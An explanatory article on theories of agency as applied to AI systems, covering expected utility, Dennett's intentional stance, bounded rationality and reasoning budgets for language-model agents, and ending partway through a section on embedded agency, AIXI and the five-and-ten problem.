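# Bounded, embedded, enactive and nested agency: four ways of describing AI systems as agents

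## What is assumed when an AI system is called an agent

An agent is something that acts on the world in pursuit of a goal. People are the usual example, but philosophers, economists and engineers also use the word for animals, firms and a growing range of computer programs. The standard account comes from decision theory, the study of how a reasoner ought to choose. It describes an idealised agent with coherent beliefs, fixed preferences and unlimited computing power, fully separate from the world it acts on. No real agent fits this description, and bounded, embedded, enactive and nested agency are four ways in which real agents, including AI systems, depart from it.

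### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Without the umbrella, the walk will be very comfortable if the weather stays dry and miserable if it rains. With the umbrella, the walk will be comfortable either way. To choose, the walker needs a probability of rain and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much the walker wants that outcome.

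If the miserable walk has a utility of 0 and the very comfortable walk has a utility of 1, the merely comfortable walk lies somewhere between. To find its utility, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (in 1926) and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (in 1944) suggested offering the walker a choice between the merely comfortable walk for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then adjusting the odds until the walker doesn't mind which they get. If that happens when the gamble gives a three-in-four chance of the very comfortable walk, the merely comfortable walk has a utility of 3/4.

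Now say the walker puts the chance of rain at 40%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and taking it has 0.75, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain is only 10%, the comparison is 0.9 against 0.75 and the umbrella stays at home. In general, the expected utility of an option $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

where $O_k$ are the outcomes it might lead to, $p_k$ their probabilities and $u$ the utility function. Expected utility theory is the view that one should prefer the option for which this sum is largest.

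Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good (continuity). If two gambles have a part in common, that part makes no difference to which the agent prefers (independence). The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money. Someone who will swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a dollar for A ends up with A again and a dollar poorer, and the same trades can then be repeated.

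An agent whose choices satisfy the theorem's conditions behaves as though it were maximising a utility function, whether or not anything inside it stores such a function or computes with it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that, under somewhat stronger conditions, an observer could recover both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences alone.

### The loop, and what it leaves out

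The umbrella example involves a single choice, but AI researchers mostly work with a repeated version of the problem, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. In chess, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The agent's task is to maximize the total reward it can expect over time, so reward takes the place of utility. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that takes its terms from this loop, a program adjusts itself by trial and error to collect more reward.

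Both versions rest on assumptions that are easy to miss, because they are mostly built into the notation.

The first assumption is unlimited computation. The umbrella problem has only two options and two kinds of weather, but a game with thirty legal moves at every turn has about 590 trillion sequences ten moves long, and the idealised agent weighs them all. It also draws every consequence of what it believes and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the exact formula for updating on evidence. *Boundedly rational agents*, a page on the Alignment Forum, points out that exact Bayesian updating takes too much computing power for any real agent, which has to use a less demanding substitute.

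The agent's preferences are assumed to come from outside and to stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes standard decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how attitudes should fit together but sets aside which desires are appropriate. In the agent-environment loop, the task's designer writes the reward. Evidence changes what the idealised agent believes, but the agent has little reason to let its preferences change, because it would judge the change by its current preferences, and a future self with different preferences would usually do worse by that standard.

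Traditional models also assume a fixed channel between agent and world, through which only observations come in and only actions go out. The rain can soak the walker but can't alter the walker's utilities or arithmetic. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant objected to this assumption in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, writing that traditional models treat agent and environment as basic ingredients with a "simple, stable input-output relation". Savage's version includes the division in its definitions, stipulating that the agent has no control over a "state of the world".

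Finally, the idealised agent is undivided, with one set of probabilities and one ranking of outcomes. A committee of three can lack a consistent ranking even if each member has one, because majority votes can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Three ways to predict a machine

None of this settles when it makes sense to call a particular machine an agent. The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could read the program and work out what its instructions yield for the current position. Dennett called this the design stance, and it relies on knowing what each part is for and on each part working properly. The player could also take the physical stance and trace the physical processes through the hardware. This would be hopelessly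 laborious for a whole game of chess, but it is the only way to foresee a breakdown, such as the machine doing nothing because it isn't plugged in. Finally, the player could work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of the game, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, in which the player treats the machine as having information and goals and predicts that it will do whatever is reasonable in light of them.

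Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so only the intentional stance was practical. He saw no need to worry about whether the computer "really" has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whatever word one uses. The choice of stance depends on one's purpose, so the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

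Dennett later resisted the reading that agency depends wholly on the observer. In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but says that only someone using the predictive strategy can discern it, and that the evidence for it is the strategy's success. An observer can try the intentional stance on anything, but the attempt may fail.

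The stance also reintroduces much of the idealised agent. Dennett argued that attributing a belief to a creature is useful only if we also assume that it believes what follows from that belief, since otherwise we cannot rule out its doing something utterly stupid. Taken strictly, this again assumes unlimited computation. In practice, people start by assuming that a system is highly rational and lower their estimate as it makes mistakes. They also need some idea of its goals. In chess, the rules provide one, and for animals Dennett looked to natural selection, which favours whatever helps them survive and breed. It is less obvious how to identify the goals of a machine with no fixed game to play and no evolutionary past.

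The systems that people now most often call AI agents consist of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. The program gives the model written instructions and a record of events so far, and the model produces more text. If that text contains a command, such as to search the web or edit a file, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and runs the model again, until the task is done or the budget runs out.

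This only partly matches the loop of observation and action. Reward is usually used during training, and there may be no reward signal once the agent is deployed. Its goal is written in its instructions, which reach the model as text, just as its observations do. The agent's memory may be a file that it can edit.

### Bounded, embedded, enactive, nested

The four terms appear together in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a dialogue between Nora Ammann and Mateusz Bagiński, two researchers who work on the theory of agents. It was published on 15 November 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment. Bagiński opens by summarising expected utility theory and asks whether Ammann considers it a confused way to think about rationality. Ammann answers "Sort of", because the theory relies on idealising assumptions that fall short for real-world agents,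 which are, for example, "bounded, embedded, enactive, nested". Ammann also objects that the theory gives a static picture of an agent and does not explain how the agent's values arise and work. Ammann lists the four terms without defining them, so the definitions have to come from other sources.

A bounded agent has limited time, memory, computation or information. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he asked for a kind of rational behaviour compatible with "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. The LessWrong page *Embedded Agency* contrasts embedded agency with theories that assume the agent is separate from the things it has beliefs about. An enactive agent produces and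 maintains itself, and things go well or badly for it according to what it needs to continue. Nested agency is agency at two or more levels at once, where an agent consists of other agents. *Hierarchical Agency*, by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, describes "a superagent composed of subagents", in a system where it is useful to think of both layers as agents.

"Embedded" has two meanings that are often confused. In cognitive science it is one of the four Es of "4E" cognition (embodied, embedded, enactive and extended), and it describes how thinking gets done. An embedded thinker relies on its surroundings to think, like a cook who lays out the ingredients in the order they'll go into the pot. In Ammann's list the word has a more basic meaning, that the agent is made of the same stuff as everything else and sits in the middle of it. The enactive idea does come from cognitive science,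 but it also has roots in the theory of choice. In *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures*, Viale and Gallagher (2026) trace models of rationality from expected value through bounded rationality to what they call enactive problem solving, which they apply to therapeutic chatbots.

One reader of the dialogue was familiar with boundedness and embeddedness, guessed that "nested" was about hierarchical agents, and asked what "enactive" meant. The answer was that it emphasises the interaction between agent and environment, and treats agency as emerging in that interaction. The reader replied, "I can't quite tell how that's different from embeddedness." It is hard to tell from that short explanation, which leaves out self-maintenance, the more promising place to look for the difference.

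### Whether the idealisation is a fault

Bagiński did not accept that being unrealistic counts against a theory. Defenders of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of ideal belief, have two standard replies to the same charge, and Bagiński applied them to expected utility. The first is that the theory may be an ideal that nobody can reach but that still shows how to improve. The second is that it may be like the physicist's ideal gas, a simplified model that captures what many real cases have in common and can be made more detailed to fit a particular case. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* finds a similar split in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. Some researchers look for the ideal agent in principle, and others try to understand the agents we actually encounter.

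The choice of reply matters because people break the theory's rules in systematic ways. The economist Maurice Allais found an example in the 1950s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. They then choose between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so under the independence condition the preference should not change, and no utility function can represent someone who chooses this way. If the theory is meant to describe human choice, it fails here. Someone who treats the theory as an ideal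 can call these choices a mistake, although many people who find independence compelling in the abstract see nothing irrational in them.

Ammann accepted part of the defence, agreeing that rationality puts important constraints on what minds can be like and that these constraints apply to any agent able to reason. But Ammann held that the theory fails in the same way throughout an agent's life, not only while the agent is still growing up, mainly because real agents keep encountering kinds of things towards which they have no attitude yet. Ammann's best guess was that even a very powerful AI could not come close enough to the ideal to keep its values fixed.

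The ideal-gas reply looks strongest for boundedness, where one can add a penalty for thinking and keep the rest of the theory. It is less clear what to add for embeddedness. Savage's table has a row for each thing the agent might do and a column for each state of a world it does not control. If an agent can rewrite its own memory, and that memory is part of the world, then the columns include something the agent does control.

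## Bounded agency: choosing well with limited computation

Savage saw that assuming unlimited computation was a problem for the theory he had helped to build. In a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so an agent that draws every consequence of its beliefs would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected this would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it.

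Four approaches to limited computation are called bounded rationality. A satisficing agent stops at the first option that is good enough. A metareasoning agent weighs the likely benefit of further thought against the time and computation it would take. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its machine can run. In the information-theoretic account, the agent has a default behaviour and incurs a penalty for departing from it. The approaches differ mainly in whether they require optimisation and, if so, who does it.

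### Satisficing

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon calls this price the aspiration level. An offer is satisfactory if it reaches that level, and the seller takes the first one that does. This rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though $25,000 is better. Simon replies that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

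The seller can calculate the acceptance price, as Simon shows in an appendix. Each day, they should refuse any offer lower than what they could expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell the house by Wednesday. On Wednesday they take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on Tuesday they should refuse anything lower than that. Tuesday's offer has an even chance of being high enough, in which case it will be $17,500 on average. A seller who still has the house on Tuesday morning can therefore expect $16,250, the average of $17,500 and $15,000, so on Monday they should refuse anything lower.

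The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the seller to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon thought real sellers rarely know this. They start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust. More generally, he suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allows about $10^{24}$ legal variations. He looked only for moves that led to clearly won positions, and so needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two test positions. Engineers use a similar method when they have several measures of success and no sound way to combine them. They might make a classifier as accurate as possible while requiring only that its running time and false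 alarm rate be good enough.

According to Simon, if the seller could measure the value of a sale and the cost of searching in the same units, there would be an optimal amount of persistence, and one could judge whether a more persistent seller was more or less rational. But he objected that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs".

### Metareasoning and its regress

Metareasoning instead assumes that an agent can at least estimate the resources its thinking will use and the benefit it will bring. Suppose the bet on a digit of π pays $10 for the right answer. A blind guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so it is worth $1 on average. Computing the digit first makes the bet worth $10, so the computation is worth doing if it costs less than $9.

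De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the general rule, which goes back to work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. The value of a computation $c$ to an agent with beliefs $b$ is

$$VOC(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b]\Big] - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $b'$ stands for the beliefs the agent might have after the computation. The term in brackets is the improvement in the best available action, which is $9 in the π example. *Learning to select computations* (2017) adds the stopping rule: when no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and takes the action that currently looks best.

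To apply the rule, an agent has to work out the value of a computation before doing it, and the rule doesn't include a way to do that. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) considers a Mars rover that is planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. Planning for longer usually leads to a better move, but it uses up power while the storm gets closer. The paper treats the choice of how long to plan as a second decision problem on top of the first. At each step, the rover either takes the next action in its current plan or runs its planning program a little longer. The better choice depends on where the rover is and how far the planning program has got.

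Lin proves that this second problem is at most polynomially harder than the first. An increase of that size is normally acceptable, but here it means that solving the second problem takes appreciably more computation than solving the first. The construction in the proof runs the planning program to completion to find out how it would progress, so the rover already has the program's answer before it can decide whether to run it. Lin doesn't show that every method has this flaw, but without further assumptions about the planning program there is no guarantee of a better one. Metareasoning also takes time, so the rover has to decide how much time to give it. This third problem takes still more computation, and it leads to a fourth.

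In practice, programmers stop the regress with a rough estimate. Lin's algorithms assume that the next step of thinking will be the last and estimate how much it would improve the plan. They repeat the estimate at every step, so the rover can keep thinking as long as each further step seems worthwhile. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes similar short-sighted methods and notes that they have outperformed planners with no metareasoning.

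The shortcut has a weakness. If computing the digit of π takes an hour, the first minute of work probably won't improve the guess, so an agent that looks only one minute ahead would never start the computation.

### Bounded optimality

Lin, not the rover, chose the shortcut, before the rover had any decisions to make. Russell and Subramanian build a definition of rationality on this division of labour in their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They ask which program is best for a given machine, rather than which action or line of thought is best.

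They had chess programs in mind. A program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and will lose on time. Such a program is rational only in principle. A bounded-optimal agent, by contrast, runs the program

$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each. $V$ is the expected utility of everything that happens when the machine runs the program in those environments. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and far fewer of these play legal chess. At least one of the chess programs must have the best expected score under tournament conditions, and any that does is bounded optimal, even if nobody knows which it is.

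This definition stops the regress because $V$ already accounts for both the time the program spends deliberating and the time it spends deciding how long to deliberate. Spending too long on either lowers the program's score. The designer solves the optimisation problem, so the agent doesn't have to.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that has three procedures for making a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The machine must act on its best answer when a deadline arrives, at a random moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure is useful only if the deadline falls in the last 3 seconds, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25,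 and no other program does better. If the deadline were fixed at 8 seconds, the 7-second procedure would be the best choice.

A small change in the machine or the deadline can therefore change which program is best. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on hard problems as any other program on the original machine. They tested this on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address and route the letter before the next one arrives. At every arrival rate they tried, a single general-purpose program on a machine four times as fast was quicker and more accurate than programs designed for particular rates.

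Designers have limited time too, and the definition doesn't cover how long they should spend looking for the best program. Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal programs only for very simple machines. They expected learning to play a large part in finding better ones, and warned that the best procedure might be "neither elegant nor illuminating". Modern machine learning fits that description fairly well. Engineers choose the hardware and the design of a neural network, and an automatic procedure then searches for settings that score well, with no guarantee of finding the best ones.

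### A price on departing from the default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent that has a default way of behaving before it does any thinking. The default, $p_0$, gives each action a probability. Thinking changes these probabilities to new ones, $p$, and the change has a cost. The agent's choices are those that maximise

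$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is ordinary expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$ and is zero if the two are the same.

The logarithm follows from requiring that narrowing down the options in two stages take the same total computation as doing it all at once. Getting from eight equally likely options to one takes three halvings, so it should take three times as much computation as one halving, and the logarithm is the only measure that works this way. Ortega and Braun point to a physical parallel, in which squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction $p$ of its box takes work proportional to $-\log p$.

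The probabilities that maximise the expression are

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} p_0(a')\, e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Take three actions with utilities of 10, 8 and 0, and a default that treats them equally.

| β | Chance of the action worth 10 | Chance of the action worth 8 | Chance of the action worth 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 7.57 |
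| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 9.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 9.96 |

With β at 0 the agent never leaves its default, and as β grows it approaches the idealised agent, which always takes the best action. In between, it does better by mixing actions than by always choosing the best one. At β = 0.5, always choosing the best action would yield 10, but the penalty for moving from an even split to certainty would be 2 × log 3, or about 2.2, leaving 7.8. The mixture in the table has a penalty of only about 1 and leaves 8.4.

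The agent can be understood as giving up 1/β units of utility for each unit of information it uses to depart from its default. Since only the product of β and $U$ appears in the formula for $p$, doubling every utility has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β. An agent that cares twice as much therefore behaves the same as one with twice the resources, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer goals from imperfect behaviour.

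Ortega and Braun also interpret β as an amount of search. In this interpretation, an agent draws actions at random from its default and keeps the best one it has seen. After three draws in the example above, it would choose the actions worth 10, 8 and 0 with probabilities of about 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, close to the row for β = 0.5. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between this agent's probabilities and those given by β shrinks exponentially as the number of draws and β grow together. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because both methods almost always choose the best action when the number of draws and β are large.

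Ortega and Braun also use random search to deal with the regress. An agent that tried to maximise the expression above would have a harder problem than the idealised agent, because it would also have to account for the resources it uses. They conclude that a bounded agent must not be able to reason about its own limits. It searches until its resources run out, and the formula is an observer's description of the results.

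The penalty in the formula is only loosely related to how much work a computer does. Picking the one correct 100-digit number out of all the possibilities carries the same penalty whether that number is the sum of two others or a prime factor of a 200-digit number. A computer can add the two numbers instantly, but factoring takes a great deal of computation. Ortega and Braun leave the penalty's connection with running time and memory for future work.

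### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use these ideas to explain why people think as they do. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out resource-rational analysis in 2020. It treats bounded rationality as what *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) calls "optimality under constraints", rather than as a departure from optimality. The researcher specifies a person's goal and surroundings, the computations the mind can perform and the resources each one uses. The researcher then works out the best strategy under those limits and compares it with what people do. A habit that looks like a mistake by the standards of expected utility theory may be a sensible use of limited time and attention.

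Griffiths also helped apply this approach to language models. These models often do better if they write out their reasoning before answering, but this takes time and money, and many models reason at length even about easy questions. De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, to reason only when it helped. For each of about 4,000 questions in science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. The reward for each chain was the increase it produced in the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token (the word fragments that language models read and write). The researchers then trained the model on the chains whose reward was above the average for their question, repeating the whole process for five rounds.

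The larger model then scored 63.5% with an average of 146 tokens of reasoning. An older training method that rewards only correct answers scored 61.9% with 215 tokens. The difference in scores is within the margin of error, so we can safely conclude that the new method matched the older one's accuracy with about a third less reasoning. To check that the models hadn't just learned to write less about everything, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions a model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. Their method widened the gap in reasoning length between the two groups, to about 50% for the smaller model.

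The trained model never calculates the value of a computation, because that calculation needs the correct answer, which is available only during training. The trainers do the metareasoning in advance, as the designer does in Russell and Subramanian's definition.

### Whether any behaviour counts as rational

If a theorist can freely choose an agent's limits, it seems that any behaviour can count as rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists regard boundedly rational agents as "utility maximizers after all", once the constraints are clear. They also follow Milton Friedman in asking only whether people behave as if they were maximizing utility under those constraints.

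Ortega and Braun's formula shows how easily this can go wrong. Suppose an agent faces the three actions worth 10, 8 and 0 and chooses them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time. If β is 0.5 and the agent's default probabilities were about 0.01, 0.11 and 0.88, these choices are optimal, even though they look like poor judgement. For any pattern of choices that gives every action some chance, there is a default that makes the pattern optimal.

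The objection has less force if the theorist has to keep the same assumptions when the agent's circumstances change. If β doubles to 1 and the default stays the same, the theory predicts that the agent will choose the three actions about 44%, 56% and 0.1% of the time, which an experiment could show to be false. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) uses a similar idea to test whether an AI system is really committed to a goal. The system must keep performing as well as its limits allow when those limits change, by switching to a more suitable strategy, so a single success under one set of limits isn't enough to pass.

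Theorists don't always accept this discipline. Ortega and Braun explain the Allais choices, in which people break the independence condition, by suggesting that β may change with the context. That might be true, but if β can take a new value for each choice, the model no longer predicts anything. Simon's approach allows another check, because a claim about satisficing describes the order in which someone considers the options and when they stop, and both leave evidence besides the final choice.

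There may also be no single elegant theory of bounded agents, only different models for different aspects of agency. On this view, expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, and its failures elsewhere don't show that a better theory exists. People who hope for a unified theory reply that a correct account of limited agents should turn into the account of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. But this is only a requirement that a unified theory would have to meet if there were one.

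The existing ideas agree when computation is unlimited but conflict when it is limited. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 7, looking at the three actions in random order, will choose the action worth 10 half the time, the action worth 8 half the time and the action worth 0 never. If the default gives each action equal probability, no value of β produces this pattern, because the two better actions are equally likely only when β is 0, and the agent then picks the worst action a third of the time. None of these ideas explains what probability to give a digit of π before computing it. A separate theory, logical induction, addresses that question.

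### Thinking budgets for language-model agents

Language-model agents are well suited to testing theories of bounded agency, because anyone running the model can count and limit the tokens it uses to reason. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across runs of models that reason before they answer, and that asking for more effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

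The simplest way to control how much computation an agent uses is to tell it its budget and how much it has used. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a model that delegates work to other models is given a total budget in its instructions. The system updates the model each time it uses another tenth of the budget, and orders it to finish when it has used nine tenths. If the model continues until the budget runs out, the system submits the most recent piece of work, even if an earlier one was better.

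*PORA* (2026) comes closer to metareasoning by leaving the decision to a separate controller. Before each action, the controller uses what has happened so far, the remaining budget and the number of rounds left to give the agent either a short or a long allowance for reasoning. *PORA* measures resource use through the end of the task, including repairs and failed requests, so a hasty step that causes trouble later doesn't count as a saving.

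A third option is to train the model to work within a fixed budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that this improves accuracy within the budget but reduces the benefit that models usually get from thinking for longer. Similarly, in Russell and Subramanian's example, the best program for one deadline needn't be the best for another.

None of these methods requires the agent to know how much thinking a task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five leading agents across four environments. At each step, the agent had to estimate upper and lower limits on the resources it still needed, and give a warning if it was unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at estimating the resources they needed, with a correlation of about 0.35. This figure is rough because the study tested so few agents, but it supports Simon's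 doubt that agents know how much effort their own searches will take. *BAGEN* also found that training can improve these estimates.

### Where the limits end and the goal begins

Computational limits blur the line between an agent and its environment. Simon observed that an organism has to work around its own slowness just as it works around obstacles, so part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie "within the skin". The rover's thinking is also an event in the world, because the storm moves while the rover thinks. But the storm can't alter the planning program, and in all of these models only the designer can change the agent's program or its goal.

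These models also keep the standard assumption that the goal is given in advance. Simon treats the ordering of payoffs as a fixed condition of the choice. He notes that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese", but he leaves this out of his formal model. Russell and Subramanian let the designer choose the utility function. The mail sorter succeeds when letters reach the right bins because its designers wanted them there. A faster processor would help it sort more letters but wouldn't give it a reason of its own to sort them.

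## Embedded agency: being part of the world one acts on

In the model of the Mars rover that has to plan before a sandstorm arrives, the rover has limited time, but the storm can't affect its planning program. On Mars, sand could get into the computer, or the rover could drive over its own antenna. A theory of embedded agency would explain how an agent can choose well when its thinking is a physical process in the world it is trying to change.

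The main account is *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment. It is an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of embedded agency and does not offer a finished theory.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function that turns a series of button presses into a series of images. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he can be unsure only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change how he thinks.

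Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Her choice is one of the events in that world, and she has no separate function to feed her actions into. Since she will take just one action, it isn't clear in what sense other actions are open to her. Her head is smaller than the world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She can also improve or damage her own thinking.

### AIXI, the player outside the game

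There is a good mathematical model of Alexei. It is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised and explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). At each step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation and a reward $r_t$, which we can write together as $x_t$. It gives a weight to every history that its actions might produce, from the first step to the last step, $m$:

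$$W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the world, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A general-purpose computer, $U$, runs the program on AIXI's actions. The sum includes only programs that produce exactly this history, so it excludes any program that contradicts what AIXI has already seen. Every extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

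At step $k$, AIXI then takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t$$

The sum on the far right is the total reward from now until the last step. The alternating maxima and sums represent AIXI choosing the best action at each future step and averaging over the world's possible responses.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. One action yields a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, and another yields 10 if the longer one is. Each yields nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 8/9 and 10/9, so AIXI chooses the second action. If the next observation contradicts the shorter program, AIXI rules it out permanently.

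No computer can run AIXI. A program could get closer to AIXI's answers by running for longer, but there would be no way to tell how close it was. AIXI is still useful as a standard, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper limit of a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds. But AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains it. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

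Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' view that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI's rule for choosing actions is fixed, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. Hutter had earlier imagined AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot that gets some of its reward for a charged battery and an undamaged body. Such a robot could learn that hammer blows reduce its reward. But the formula has a maximum at every later step, so AIXI would plan as if it could go on choosing its best action after a hammer had smashed its computer. (Hutter also described AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but meant only that it interacts with one.)

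The obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter studied this modified agent in about the simplest world possible, where the reward is always a copy of the action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes sure of this pattern. However, an adversary would have to pick those sequences, and the agent might never produce one itself, so it is not known whether the repair fails in ordinary use.

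### Four marks of an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which Emmy differs from Alexei.

An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. A designer's list of a robot's sensors and motors can leave out some of the ways the robot is affected and affects others. For example, heat from the motors can disturb the sensors, and people nearby can infer from the fan noise that the robot is computing heavily.

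An embedded agent is smaller than its environment. This problem differs from boundedness because a faster computer wouldn't solve it. The new computer would also be part of the world that the agent has to model.

An embedded agent can reason about and improve itself. For example, a language-model agent with access to its own files might read the program that runs it and edit the notes that serve as its memory.

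Finally, she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so whatever can happen to other objects can happen to her, including to the parts she thinks with.

These features are hard to separate. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to rearrange. If her environment is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear which outputs are hers.

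### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose Emmy can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. She should take the ten. To work this out, she has to compare what would happen if she took each bill. But if she understands her own program, she may already know that she will take the ten. She would normally calculate her chance of ending up with five dollars if she takes the five by dividing the probability that she takes it and gets five dollars by the probability that she takes it. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

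Something worse can happen to an agent that reasons by logical proof. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

```
Universe:
    if Agent() = 10, return 10
    if Agent() = 5, return 5

Agent:
    spend some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form
        "if Agent() = 5 then Universe() = x, and
         if Agent() = 10 then Universe() = y"
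    if there is such a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

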